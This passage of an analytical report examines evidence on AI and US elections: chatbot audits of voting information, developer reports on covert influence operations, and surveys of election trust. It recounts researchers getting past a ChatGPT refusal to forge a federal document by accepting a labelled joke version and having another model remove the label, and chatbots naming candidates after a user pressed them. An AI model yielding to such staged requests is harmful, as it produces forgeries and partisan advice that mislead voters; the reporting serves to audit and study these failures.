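The experiments on X were too small for this exact problem to be serious, since few of the participants' friends would have been in the study. In the example, if only a few people scattered among millions had the calmer feed, they would reach 32 while everyone else stayed at 30. The measured effect would again be 2 points, this time because the trial never gave the calmer feed to most people's friends.

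Interference can also make a small trial overstate the effect of a change. A campaign won't notice if a thousand people stop seeing its angriest posts, but if everyone stopped seeing them, it might post twice as many or spend more on television. Allcott and colleagues similarly warn about their own study that deactivating many users' accounts at once could change how people get information and what the media cover.

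Researchers can measure more of the influence between friends by randomizing whole regions. For example, a trial could give the calmer feed to everyone in some towns and nobody in the others. If friends always live in the same town, the averages are 36 and 30, and the trial finds the full 6 points. But real friendships cross town boundaries. If a fifth of each person's friends live elsewhere, and half of those friends have the calmer feed, the averages become 35.6 and 30.4. The difference of 5.2 points is still much closer to 6 than the 2 points from randomizing individuals.

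A platform could reduce this leakage by grouping users who mostly interact with each other and assigning each group to one feed. Outside researchers rarely have the data to do that. A chatbot's developer usually doesn't know who its users' friends are either, so grouping them by region is probably more practical.

Both designs need many more participants for the same precision, because a thousand neighbors or friends, who share news, events and opinions, provide less information than a thousand strangers. Both also miss effects that reach every region at once. If calmer feeds led national broadcasters to drop a rumor about the vote count, voters in the untreated towns would hear less of it too, and comparing towns would not capture that benefit.

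## Audits and usage reports on deployed AI systems

The experiments on social media feeds measured people's attitudes, but people, not AI models, wrote most of the posts. Evidence about chatbots in everyday use comes from audits, in which outside researchers ask a chatbot questions and check its answers, and from reports in which developers describe how people use or misuse their products.

Output checks are well suited to catching wrong dates and deadlines, but a check for deception or misuse won't necessarily test whether an honest question got an accurate answer. Audits measure how often wrong answers reach users.

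### Wrong answers about how to vote

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit that studies democracy, commissioned an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. The audit uses real voters' questions about voting rules, candidates and likely winners. In October 2026, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Errors in 5.9% of the answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step.

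On voting questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated information about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. When asked how to vote in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the study through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts directly to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and website answers in a separate internal study and found them comparable. This is the right comparison, but outsiders would need to see the paired answers to check the result.

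Meta made a similar objection in early 2024, after a study of five models found that more than half of their election answers were inaccurate. The study counted harmful and incomplete answers as inaccurate. According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta replied that the researchers had tested Llama 2, a model for developers. Meta said its consumer chatbot had mostly directed users to official sources when given the same prompts.

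*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports a larger audit, which the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research organization, ran in June 2026. ISD asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 responses. Fifteen of the questions were ones an ordinary voter might ask, and five were leading questions about disputed claims. For the ordinary questions, a language model first compared each response with a reference answer that researchers had compiled from official sources. Seven analysts then coded the responses by hand.

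Across all six models, 71% of the English answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. About 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% of the time. In Spanish, only 55% of the six models' answers were accurate and complete, mainly because they left out more details.

ISD counts only the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the English total, as potentially misleading enough to affect someone's ability to vote. That share may be too low, because ISD's coding rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. By that definition, nearly all of the 29% could stop someone from voting or having their ballot counted.

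Both audits found Claude less accurate than ChatGPT, so the difference probably doesn't come from one unlucky set of questions. But ISD also tested every model except Meta's through an API, and de la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge that consumer products may have additional safeguards. So the agreement between the audits doesn't resolve Anthropic's objection.

### Conspiracy theories and new rumors

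The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether chatbots would agree with election conspiracy theories. Its researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories and repeatedly challenged the chatbots' answers. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, study co-author Lawrence Norden says that every chatbot disputed every theory. He had expected them to give in, because chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them.

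The answers were less reliable on details. The study's appendix reports at least one factual error in 32.5% of responses and a citation problem in 34.7%, according to MundoNow's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). A chatbot could correctly reject a claim about rigged voting machines and still get the date of an investigation wrong. Norden worries that such mistakes could make the rebuttals less convincing.

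ISD's leading questions produced a similar result. The models refuted 91% of them in English and affirmed only four of 300. They had more trouble with vaguer concerns than with specific allegations about past elections, which journalists had already investigated. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots, in North Carolina.

New rumors are even harder to catch. In late October 2026, a video that was probably altered with AI appeared to show a former student accusing a Texas Senate candidate of sexual misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the unfounded claim when the monitoring group NewsGuard asked about it. The tools cited fact-checks when AFP ran its own test after the video had been widely debunked, but anyone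 who asked earlier could have received the false claim.

The Brennan Center also asked AI tools to make fake evidence of election fraud. One ChatGPT model refused to forge a federal document about a cover-up but offered a joke version from a "Department of Hypothetical Security," labeled as fake. The researchers accepted, then had another ChatGPT model remove the label and change the name to the Department of Homeland Security. An output check could reasonably have approved the labeled joke, but it should have blocked the final document. A check that covered only the second request might have treated it as a minor edit.

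### Why the error rates differ

Two other organizations got very different results. States United, a nonprofit that works on elections, found no factual errors in 402 answers from ChatGPT and Google AI in early 2026 (*AI and Elections*). Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, found at least one error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In a later Forum AI study of eight models, the figure was almost 40%.

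| Audit | Subject | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, October 2026 | Voting logistics | 13.9% outdated or inaccurate, 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| ISD, June 2026 | Voting rules in ten states | 29% flawed, 12% outdated or inaccurate (in English) |
| Brennan Center, 2026 | Conspiracy theories | 32.5% with a factual error |
| States United, January–February 2026 | Voting and candidates in three states | No factual errors |
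| Forum AI, May 2026 | Elections | Nearly 36% with a factual error |

Much of the variation comes from what counts as a failure. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, the failure rate in its May study rose to 90%. States United found no false statements, but ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor.

Longer answers also contain more claims that could be wrong. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, about 10% of answers with five claims will contain an error, compared with 33% of those with 20. A chatbot that explains the history of a conspiracy theory can therefore do worse on this measure than one that gives a single deadline, even if its claims are just as accurate.

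In the States United study, error rates fell to zero from 6.9% for Google AI and 8.2% for ChatGPT in the autumn of 2025. The products may well have improved, but the fall overstates how much. Partway through the study, Google AI began answering many election questions with a list of links and no explanation, which leaves almost nothing to get wrong. At least 79 of the 402 responses were in this format. The autumn error rates also came from six states, whereas the later round covered three.

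Audit results also depend on the questions asked. ISD picked states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and among these states the share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged from 7% in Georgia to 28% in Ohio. Wording made a difference in Utah. Mail ballots there have a field for four digits of identification, but officials can verify a voter's signature if the field is blank. When ISD asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained the signature alternative.

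An average across chatbots also depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose ChatGPT received 80% of voting questions, and Claude and Copilot received 10% each. With IFPG's approximate rates for the three, about 14% of the answers people received would be wrong or outdated. An average that gave each chatbot equal weight would be 23%.

Audits become outdated as products change. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* describes a partnership, starting in the fall of 2026, through which the nonprofit Democracy Works supplies ChatGPT with information about registration, polling places and deadlines. ISD's June test came too early to measure the partnership's effect. An older study, described in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026), found errors in nearly 10% of 107 ChatGPT answers collected on a single day in October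 2024. Some answers still described Joe Biden as a presidential candidate. An MIT project, described in Abazorius's *Q&A* (2026), now tracks changes in chatbots' election answers in real time.

A test of single replies can miss what happens when a user persists. NPR asked five chatbots whom a voter should choose in New York's state elections, and all five initially declined to answer. After NPR wrote that the voter was in a hurry and wanted a quick list, four named candidates who matched the voter's stated politics.

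### From an error rate to a number of voters

An error rate alone can't tell us how many people an error affected. For voting instructions, the calculation is:

people affected = questions asked × share of answers that mislead × share of people who act on them × share not corrected in time

Suppose 1 million voters each ask a chatbot one question about how to vote. At IFPG's rate of 5.9%, 59,000 of them get a misleading answer. If 5% of those people act on it and nobody corrects them in time, 2,950 people might miss a deadline, bring the wrong documents or go to the wrong place. The 1 million and 5% figures are invented for illustration.

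Changing one number at a time gives very different results:

| Assumption changed | People affected |
|---|---|
| None | 2,950 |
| 10 million questions | 29,500 |
| 12% of answers mislead, as in ISD's English test | 6,000 |
| 1% of people act on the answer | 590 |
| 20% of people act on the answer | 11,800 |
| 90% of those people learn the truth in time | 295 |

Combining the lowest values gives 59 people, and combining the highest gives 240,000. The difference between the two audits' error rates accounts for only a factor of two in this range. The audits don't measure any of the other three numbers, which account for a factor of 2,000.

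Estimates of how many political questions people ask chatbots are rough. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate by Evertune, an AI-marketing company, that people ask 650,000 each week. NOTUS does not explain how Evertune arrived at this number, and many of the questions are about candidates and policies rather than how to vote.

Surveys suggest heavier use. *Before the Ballot Box, a Ballot Bot?* (Scriber, 2026) cites a poll by the American Association of Political Consultants in which one in five voters asked AI tools election questions. AFP reports another survey in which two in five Americans said they had searched for election information with AI. In a country with 100 million voters, one in five is 20 million people. At 650,000 questions a week, they would need about 31 weeks to ask one question each. Either most of these people ask very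 few questions, or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

Errors differ in how many people act on them and how many learn the truth in time. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave ISD the wrong date for Election Day, November 4, 2026, which is a day late. Most voters would hear the correct date from the news, a campaign or a neighbor. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave Forum AI November 3 as the last day for Pennsylvanians to request a mail ballot, a week after the real deadline. Few people would correct that error, and a voter who trusted the answer might not learn of the mistake until the deadline had passed.

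Some errors would do almost no harm. All six models in ISD's test wrongly said, in at least one language, that Pennsylvania could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had left the date off the envelope or written the wrong one. Someone who believed this would probably fill in the date more carefully. But in Arizona, most models said voters had five business days after the election to fix a signature problem, when they had five calendar days. In 2026, a voter who believed this would think the deadline was Tuesday, November 10, instead of Sunday, November 8, and would lose their vote if they waited until Monday to fix the problem. ISD coded both errors as outdated.

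The 2,950 people are also not a net loss of votes, because some would have found the same mistake on an old web page and others would not have voted anyway. The calculation also leaves out people whom chatbots help. If 1% of the other 941,000 answers enabled someone to vote who otherwise wouldn't have, that would be 9,410 people, more than three times the number affected by misleading answers, though nobody has measured that percentage either.

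The same calculation would not work for trust in elections, because accurate answers can affect it too. The Brennan Center's results suggest that some conversations could raise trust by rebutting false claims. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to ask the people who had them.

### What developers can see

Developers could fill in the first unknown in the calculation because they have records of what people ask. But reading millions of private conversations would be intrusive, so Anthropic built Clio, which it described in 2024. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar conversations, and a model gives each group a title and a description. Analysts see the groups and their sizes, but Clio withholds any group with too few users, because even a summary might reveal who they were.

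A tool like this could show how many people had asked about mail-ballot deadlines in a given week. Auditors could then test the questions people ask, in proportion to how often they ask them. But Clio's groups don't show whether a user believed an answer or acted on it. The protection for small groups could also hide local rumors. A rumor about one polling station might appear in only 20 conversations, too few for the system to show, even though those 20 people could be a large share of the voters there.

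Developers also look for deliberate misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic set up operations centers for the 2026 midterms. Staff at OpenAI's center review prompts that software has flagged as attempts to create false text or images about the election, according to Myers in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation*.

Investigators can find campaigns by connecting accounts and activity that look unremarkable on their own. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June 2026, describes two groups of accounts that probably originated in China. One generated social media comments and images claiming that data centers were raising families' electricity bills. Many Americans sincerely say the same thing, so little in a single comment would justify blocking it if each output were checked separately. OpenAI banned the accounts because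 they appeared to belong to a covert influence operation.

An investigation can also uncover activity outside a developer's own product. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with AI-generated posts promoting a supposed expert institute in Israel. Investigators followed them to a website with copied academic work and an index that praised Russia's "sovereignty." OpenAI concluded that the campaign had probably reached relatively small audiences.

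Anthropic reported in April 2025 on a commercial influence operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake social media personas. The operation also used Claude to decide when the accounts should like, share or comment on real users' posts. A decision to like a post contains no false or hostile text that a check on individual outputs could detect.

### How OpenAI rates a campaign's impact

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far a campaign spreads beyond where it started. Category 1 campaigns stay within one community on one platform. A campaign reaches Category 4 when mainstream media pick it up and Category 5 when prominent people, such as politicians or celebrities, amplify it. It reaches Category 6 if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

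OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on October 8, 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian operation. According to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5, the first time it had given that rating, and the Iranian operation Category 4.

The Russian operation ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. The center's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. OpenAI found evidence that the operation had led politicians in several countries to comment publicly, as CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports.

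It is much less clear how much of this was due to AI. The employees seem to have written much of the center's published material themselves (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT most for internal reports, but they also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Output checks could have blocked the forgeries, but there would have been little reason to block a routine progress report, and blocking one might only have made the operators write it themselves.

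The Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The articles reached readers because editors chose to publish them. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, but OpenAI found little evidence that these attracted much engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

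The scale is useful because it separates campaigns that people noticed from those that only produced a lot of text, but it doesn't measure changes in opinion. One comment from a politician can put a campaign in Category 5 even if voters ignore it, while misleading posts that change many people's minds within one online community could stay in Category 1.

OpenAI also had access to the operators' own reports on their success, but in both campaigns these appeared to exaggerate the results. CNA reports that OpenAI couldn't confirm all of the Russian operators' claims, and that its models had been asked by the operators to find events they could take credit for but had played no part in.

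### What developers' reports leave out

OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts were involved in the October cases. The reports also describe only the campaigns that investigators detected. If OpenAI exposed twice as many campaigns next year, the cause could be more misuse, better detection or a larger team.

The reports also don't cover activity on other systems. After the ban, the Russian operators could have switched to another chatbot or run an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on their own computers. If one company reports no campaigns, we therefore learn little about AI use across a whole election.

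After text leaves a product, its developer usually has to search for it like anyone else, and outside researchers have struggled to find it. Researchers at New York University worked with the American Association of Political Consultants to build a public database of AI use in political communication, but found only 71 examples (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025, *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*).

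They had asked consultants to submit examples but received very few, perhaps because voters tend to dislike political uses of AI. They then searched Meta's and Google's ad libraries by hand for a small gray line labeling an ad "digitally created." They couldn't filter for the label because it wasn't in the downloadable data. Three other databases also had fewer than 100 examples each. A Purdue University team found just under 500, going back to 2017, but its count included posts by ordinary users.

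Seventy-one examples are too few to estimate how common AI was in the 2024 campaign, and many were already well known, such as the fake Biden calls. Brennen and colleagues reject both the claim that AI had transformed the election and the claim that it hardly mattered, because there was too little data to support either. They propose adding a column to the downloadable ad data to record whether each ad used AI. Researchers could then count labeled ads, but the column wouldn't cover unpaid posts, private messages or ads whose makers hid their use of AI.

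## Surveys of trust in elections and hostility between parties

Surveys measure trust in elections and hostility between parties directly, while audits and developers' reports describe what AI systems produce. But AI is only one of many things that could change this trust or hostility.

### Confidence in the vote count since 2024

Researchers at UC San Diego have surveyed Americans about elections since 2022. *Trust in American Elections Has Declined Since 2024* (Kousser, Prather and colleagues, 2026) reports how many people were "very" or "somewhat" confident in an accurate national vote count. The winter survey covered 11,406 eligible voters between December 19, 2025 and January 12, 2026. The researchers surveyed another 5,016 adults from September 1 to 9, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fewer than half of Americans expect midterm elections to be 'free and fair'* (2026). KPBS's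 *UCSD survey finds fewer than half of Americans trust US elections* (2026) gives the overall figure for September.

| Time of survey | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the 2024 election | 70% | 89% | 54% |
| Just after the 2024 election | 77% | 77% | 82% |
| December 2025–January 2026 | 60% | 64% | 65% |
| September 2026 | 55% | 63% | 58% |

Confidence in September 2026 was 15 points lower than on the eve of the 2024 election. Both figures are expectations about an upcoming election. Confidence was 22 points below its peak, but the peak is less comparable because it was a judgment about an election that was already over.

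The baseline also changes which party seems to have lost more trust. Measured from just after the 2024 election, Republicans' confidence fell by 24 points and Democrats' by 14. Measured from just before it, Democrats' confidence fell by 26 points and Republicans' rose by 4.

Pew Research Center (2026) tracks only people's expectations of how elections will be conducted. In July 2026, 55% of 3,554 adults were confident that the midterms would be conducted fairly and accurately, compared with 61% in 2024, 64% in 2022 and 59% in 2020. These totals hide much larger changes within each party. Between 2020 and 2022, confidence fell from 75% to 46% among Republicans and rose from 46% to 81% among Democrats, while the national figure rose by only 5 points.

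The wording of the question affects the results too. In the two months before the 2026 midterms, polls measured confidence at between 45% and about 60%. The lowest figure came from an AP-NORC poll of 925 registered voters, in which Swenson and Sanders (2026) include only people with "a great deal" or "quite a bit" of confidence in the count. The highest came from ABC News' *About 6 in 10 Americans are confident the election will be conducted fairly and accurately* (2026).

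UC San Diego also asked in September whether the midterms would be "free and fair," and 49% said yes, 23% said no and 28% didn't know. When the researchers asked what the phrase meant, many people mentioned the vote count, but about a quarter brought up things like access to voting, freedom from intimidation or a real choice of candidates.

Wording can even affect which party appears more trusting. In Pew's April 2020 figures, Republicans were much more trusting than Democrats. AP-NORC's *Few think our democracy is working well these days* (2022) reports that in 2020, 28% of Republicans were confident in an accurate count for president, compared with 51% of Democrats. Opinion may have changed between the two polls, but a researcher who combined the two series would probably find a change partly caused by the different wording.

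### Before and after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026. UC San Diego surveyed 3,430 adults from November 9 to 16 and found that 66% thought the midterms had been free and fair, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Election trust rebounds as two-thirds of Americans say midterms 'free and fair'* (2026).

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 10,247 adults in the same week, including 7,692 who said they had voted. Of these voters, 83% thought the elections across the country had been run very or somewhat well. The figure was 97% among people who voted for a Democratic House candidate and 63% among those who voted for a Republican. Pew's 83% looks better than UC San Diego's result partly because it leaves out people who didn't vote.

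A few questions appeared in similar form before and after the election. The earlier figures for the two questions about counting come from a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, run from September 28 to October 4, that included 3,917 registered voters.

| Question | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterms free and fair (UC San Diego) | 55% | 93% | 55% | 46% |
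| In-person votes counted as intended (Pew) | 81% | 97% | 84% | 76% |
| Mail votes counted as intended (Pew) | 64% | 94% | 42% | 44% |

Republicans' confidence in mail ballots hardly changed; it had also been 41% after the 2022 midterms. Perhaps the Republicans who distrust mail voting made up their minds years ago, so losing an election gave them little reason to trust it less.

These surveys questioned different people each time. The States United Democracy Center, the nonprofit that also audited chatbots' election answers, questioned the same 1,222 people just before and after the election for its *Survey* (2026). The share who were completely or fairly confident that American elections are free, fair and secure rose from 47% to 54%. Among Democrats it rose from 56% to 73%, but the share of Republicans with little or no confidence rose from 34% to 39%.

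The overall rise of 7 points in the States United survey is much smaller than the 17-point rise in UC San Diego's. States United asked about American elections in general, and one good experience might not change people's views of those much. UC San Diego asked only about the midterms, and many people who had said "don't know" in September could give an answer in November.

### Winners, losers and surprise

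Supporters of the winning side usually trust an election more than supporters of the losing side. Texas Public Radio's *Trump initially accepted the midterm results, but most GOP voters doubt they were fair* (2026) reports that Thad Kousser, who co-directs the UC San Diego center, says trust would ideally swing by about 10 points in either direction. Republicans' confidence in the national count was 22% after Donald Trump lost in 2020, more than 80% after he won in 2024, and 52% after the 2026 midterms.

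Surprise makes people lose more trust in an election. *Suspicious Minds* uses a national survey that questioned people before and after the 2020 presidential election. People who lost unexpectedly lowered their rating of the election's integrity by about 0.52 points more than people who had expected to lose. Even Biden supporters who had failed to predict his victory lowered their ratings by 0.28 points on the same comparison. If surprise has this effect, a chatbot that confidently predicted the wrong winner might lower trust without mentioning fraud. The study didn't involve chatbots, so this is only an inference.

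A gap in satisfaction with democracy between voters on the winning and losing sides isn't always a bad sign. *The costs of electoral fraud* (Fortin-Rittberger, Harfst and Dingler, 2017) compared many countries and found this gap where officials ran elections impartially, but not where elections showed signs of manipulation. A small gap could therefore mean that losers accept a fair result or that nobody has much faith in the process.

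Fear before an election can also raise trust after it. In Zambia, where President Edgar Lungu lost in 2021, people who had worried more about political intimidation or violence were more likely to gain trust in elections after the vote. *Where Are the Sore Losers?* suggests that this was because what they feared didn't happen, or was milder than expected. Kousser gives a similar explanation for the 38-point rise in trust among American Democrats in 2026, many of whom had feared that the federal government would seize ballots or send agents to polling places. On that explanation, part of the rise was relief, which a researcher who surveyed people only after the vote could easily mistake for long-standing confidence.

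### Fraud claims, redistricting and immigration agents

There is experimental evidence that leaders' fraud claims lower confidence in elections. In *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2021) showed some participants such claims after the 2018 midterms. The claims lowered confidence mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump, but did not lower support for democracy itself. Corrections from mainstream sources didn't measurably restore confidence.

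Seeing Trump's own tweets had a similar effect, according to Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who worked on that study and on the 2020 Facebook experiments. The tweets lowered trust and made people more likely to think elections were rigged, "but only among his supporters," he said in a webinar that KPBS reported. Accepting defeat can have the opposite effect. Lauren Prather, the UC San Diego center's other co-director, thinks Republicans' trust fell relatively little in 2026 partly because Trump and many losing candidates initially accepted the results.

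Later experiments with corrections had more encouraging results. Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2024) tested two approaches in the United States and Brazil. One used statements from credible sources that an election had been sound. The other, called prebunking, warned people about false claims they might encounter and explained how officials keep elections secure. Both approaches raised confidence in elections in both countries. The earlier failure may have been due to the particular corrections or their sources, so it doesn't show that corrections can't work.

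Redistricting differs from the other causes of distrust because the complaint has a factual basis, so some of the distrust is probably warranted. Several Republican-led states redrew their congressional districts mid-decade to help their party, and California redrew its own to help Democrats. In September 2026, 48% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans doubted that district lines fairly reflected what voters wanted.

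The prospect of immigration agents at polling places divided the public more sharply. In the same survey, 35% said that the presence of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents would make them less confident in the count, and 23% said it would make them more confident. Nearly 60% of Democrats said they would be less confident, while about 46% of Republicans said they would be more confident. The share who expected intimidation also varied by race, from 11% of white respondents to 49% of Black respondents. Respondents may be wrong about how they would react, but their answers suggest that a single event could raise trust among members of one party and lower it among members of the other.

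Worry about AI differed much less by party. Misleading deepfakes (realistic fake audio or video made with AI) concerned 79% of Democrats, 76% of Republicans and 75% of independents. Such similar levels of worry can't by themselves explain why Democrats' confidence in the count fell 26 points between the eve of the 2024 election and September 2026 while Republicans' rose 4, though worry might have lowered confidence a little in both parties. The surveys also don't record whether worried respondents had ever seen a deepfake.

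### How small a change a survey can detect

Two separate surveys of 5,000 people each would usually detect a change as small as about 2.8 percentage points, as would a trial with 5,000 people in each group. UC San Diego measured a fall well above that, from 60% to 55%, between January and September 2026. To detect a change of 0.1 points, each survey would need about 3.9 million people.

Smaller polls can miss large changes. In the AP-NORC series, registered voters' confidence fell from 50% in 2022 to 45% in 2026, when the poll's margin of error was 4.2 points. If the 2022 poll had the same margin, a comparison of the two would usually detect only changes of about 8.5 points or more, so the 5-point fall could be due to chance. The overall fall combines a drop from 75% to 55% among Democrats with a rise from 26% to 38% among Republicans.

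Surveying the same people twice makes smaller changes detectable, because a person's earlier answer predicts much of their later one. If the correlation between the two answers is 0.7, a panel of 1,222 people, the size of States United's, would usually detect a change of about 3.1 points, compared with 5.7 for two separate samples of that size. The panel would be nearly as sensitive as two separate surveys of 5,000 people, but a change of 0.1 points would still be far too small for it to detect reliably.

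These calculations cover only chance differences in who was sampled. UC San Diego recruits people online, matches them to the population on characteristics such as age and race, and removes those who fail attention checks. People who join online survey panels may still be more or less trusting than the rest of the population. If that difference stays the same from one survey to the next, it mostly cancels out when the surveys are compared, but a new recruitment method could produce a difference that looks like a change in opinion.

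Even a perfectly measured change would not show how much of it AI caused. Suppose AI had lowered confidence in the vote count by 2 points by September 2026. Without AI, UC San Diego would have found 57% instead of 55%, but it can't observe that figure. The rest of the fall since January could have come from redistricting, fraud claims, fear of ICE or something nobody asked about.

A rise in trust can hide harm in the same way. The share of people who called the midterms free and fair was 17 points higher than the share who had expected them to be, but it might have been 19 points higher without AI. Researchers can't tell from a national survey, because it doesn't include a comparison group of people who experienced the same election and heard the same leaders but had less exposure to AI.

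### Forty years of growing hostility

The long series on affective polarization in the United States comes from feeling thermometers. In *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2024) calculate that Americans rated their own party 27.4 points warmer than the other party in 1978 and 56.3 points warmer in 2020, an average rise of about 0.7 points a year. This rise preceded ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so chatbots cannot have caused it.

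The same study covers 12 wealthy democracies over about four decades. Hostility between parties grew most in the United States, grew less in five other countries, and fell in the remaining six. Internet use spread in all 12, so the internet alone can't explain why hostility grew in some and fell in others. This is also a reason to be a little cautious about predicting that AI will increase hostility everywhere, although AI may work differently.

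The existing trend also makes an effect of AI hard to detect. If the gap varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 30 points, two surveys of 5,000 people would usually detect a change of about 1.7 points. The existing trend would take more than two years to produce that change. If AI sped up the trend by a tenth, from 0.7 to 0.77 points a year, the additional change would take more than 20 years to reach 1.7 points. Researchers could hardly assume that the trend would otherwise have stayed the same for that long.

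### When politicians dismiss real evidence as fake

Some effects of AI on trust don't come from any particular output. When people know that AI can fabricate recordings, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) reports five survey experiments with 15,287 Americans. Participants read about or watched coverage of a real scandal involving one of four politicians, two from each party. Some then saw the politician dismiss the story as misinformation, either by stressing how hard it is to know what is true or by rallying supporters against opponents and the media. Others saw no response.

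For scandals described in text, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in February 2021 and 0.24 in November 2022. Rallying supporters raised it by 0.15 and 0.21 in the same two months. In the 2021 experiment, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%.

The results for video were weaker and less consistent. Neither strategy worked in 2021, but in 2022 rallying supporters raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then more people had heard of deepfakes, which may have made the claim easier to believe. The 2022 experiment also took place just after an election, when party loyalties may have been stronger. The text and video results aren't perfectly comparable, because the politician denied the text story but claimed that the video was a deepfake. Both experiments also predate today's video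 generators.

Schiff and colleagues measured support for politicians who were no longer in office, not trust in elections. In an election, a losing candidate might claim that a real video of officials correctly replacing spoiled ballots is a deepfake. An output check would have nothing to block, because the video is real and the candidate can deny it without AI. Fact-checking looks more promising, because it could eliminate the politician's gains in support in one of the experiments.

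Denying a recording is more effective when people think fakes are common. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a viewer's doubt as a probability that we can calculate. Suppose a viewer thinks that 10 of every 100 political recordings are fake. With no other information, they should have 10% doubt about any one recording, and that doubt is the liar's dividend. If news reports convince them that the number is 40, their doubt rises to 40%, even if nobody has made more fakes.

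The same reasoning applies to digital signatures, which can prove that a particular camera or news organization made a recording. Suppose 90 of the 100 recordings are genuine and 80 of those are signed. Nobody can plausibly deny the signed ones. But half of the 20 unsigned recordings are fake, so a politician caught by a bystander with an old phone that can't sign recordings benefits from a 50% chance that an unsigned recording is fake, up from 10% without signatures.

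### When warnings lower trust

If believing that fakes are common makes it easier to dismiss real evidence, warnings about AI could do harm. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. People warned about deepfakes were no better at identifying manipulated videos, but were more likely to think the videos they watched, including real ones, were fake.

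In *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) found that sweeping warnings about disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and increased their support for strict limits on online speech. Satisfaction with democracy isn't the same as trust in the vote count, so the size of any effect on elections remains uncertain.

The prebunking experiments in the United States and Brazil seem to conflict with these results, because their messages also warned people about false claims but raised confidence in elections. The most likely explanation is that the messages also described how officials protect the vote. Learning only that fakes are everywhere gives people a reason to doubt everything, but if they also learn how officials check ballots, they have a way to judge a claim of fraud. The experiments also measured different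 outcomes, so the results may not conflict.

More than three-quarters of Americans were worried about deepfakes two months before the 2026 midterms. That figure doesn't measure how much the worry lowered their trust, or how much of it came from warnings rather than from deepfakes they had seen. Developers' reports on influence operations add to these warnings. The reports would probably do less damage if they made clear how few people a campaign had reached, as OpenAI did for the Russian campaign with the fake Israeli institute.

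## Reports on particular elections

A national survey can show that trust has fallen, but not which of many events lowered it. Reports on a particular election start instead with a known advertisement, phone call or network of accounts. Investigators can often work out who made it and roughly how many people it reached, but they find it much harder to tell whether it changed anyone's vote.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

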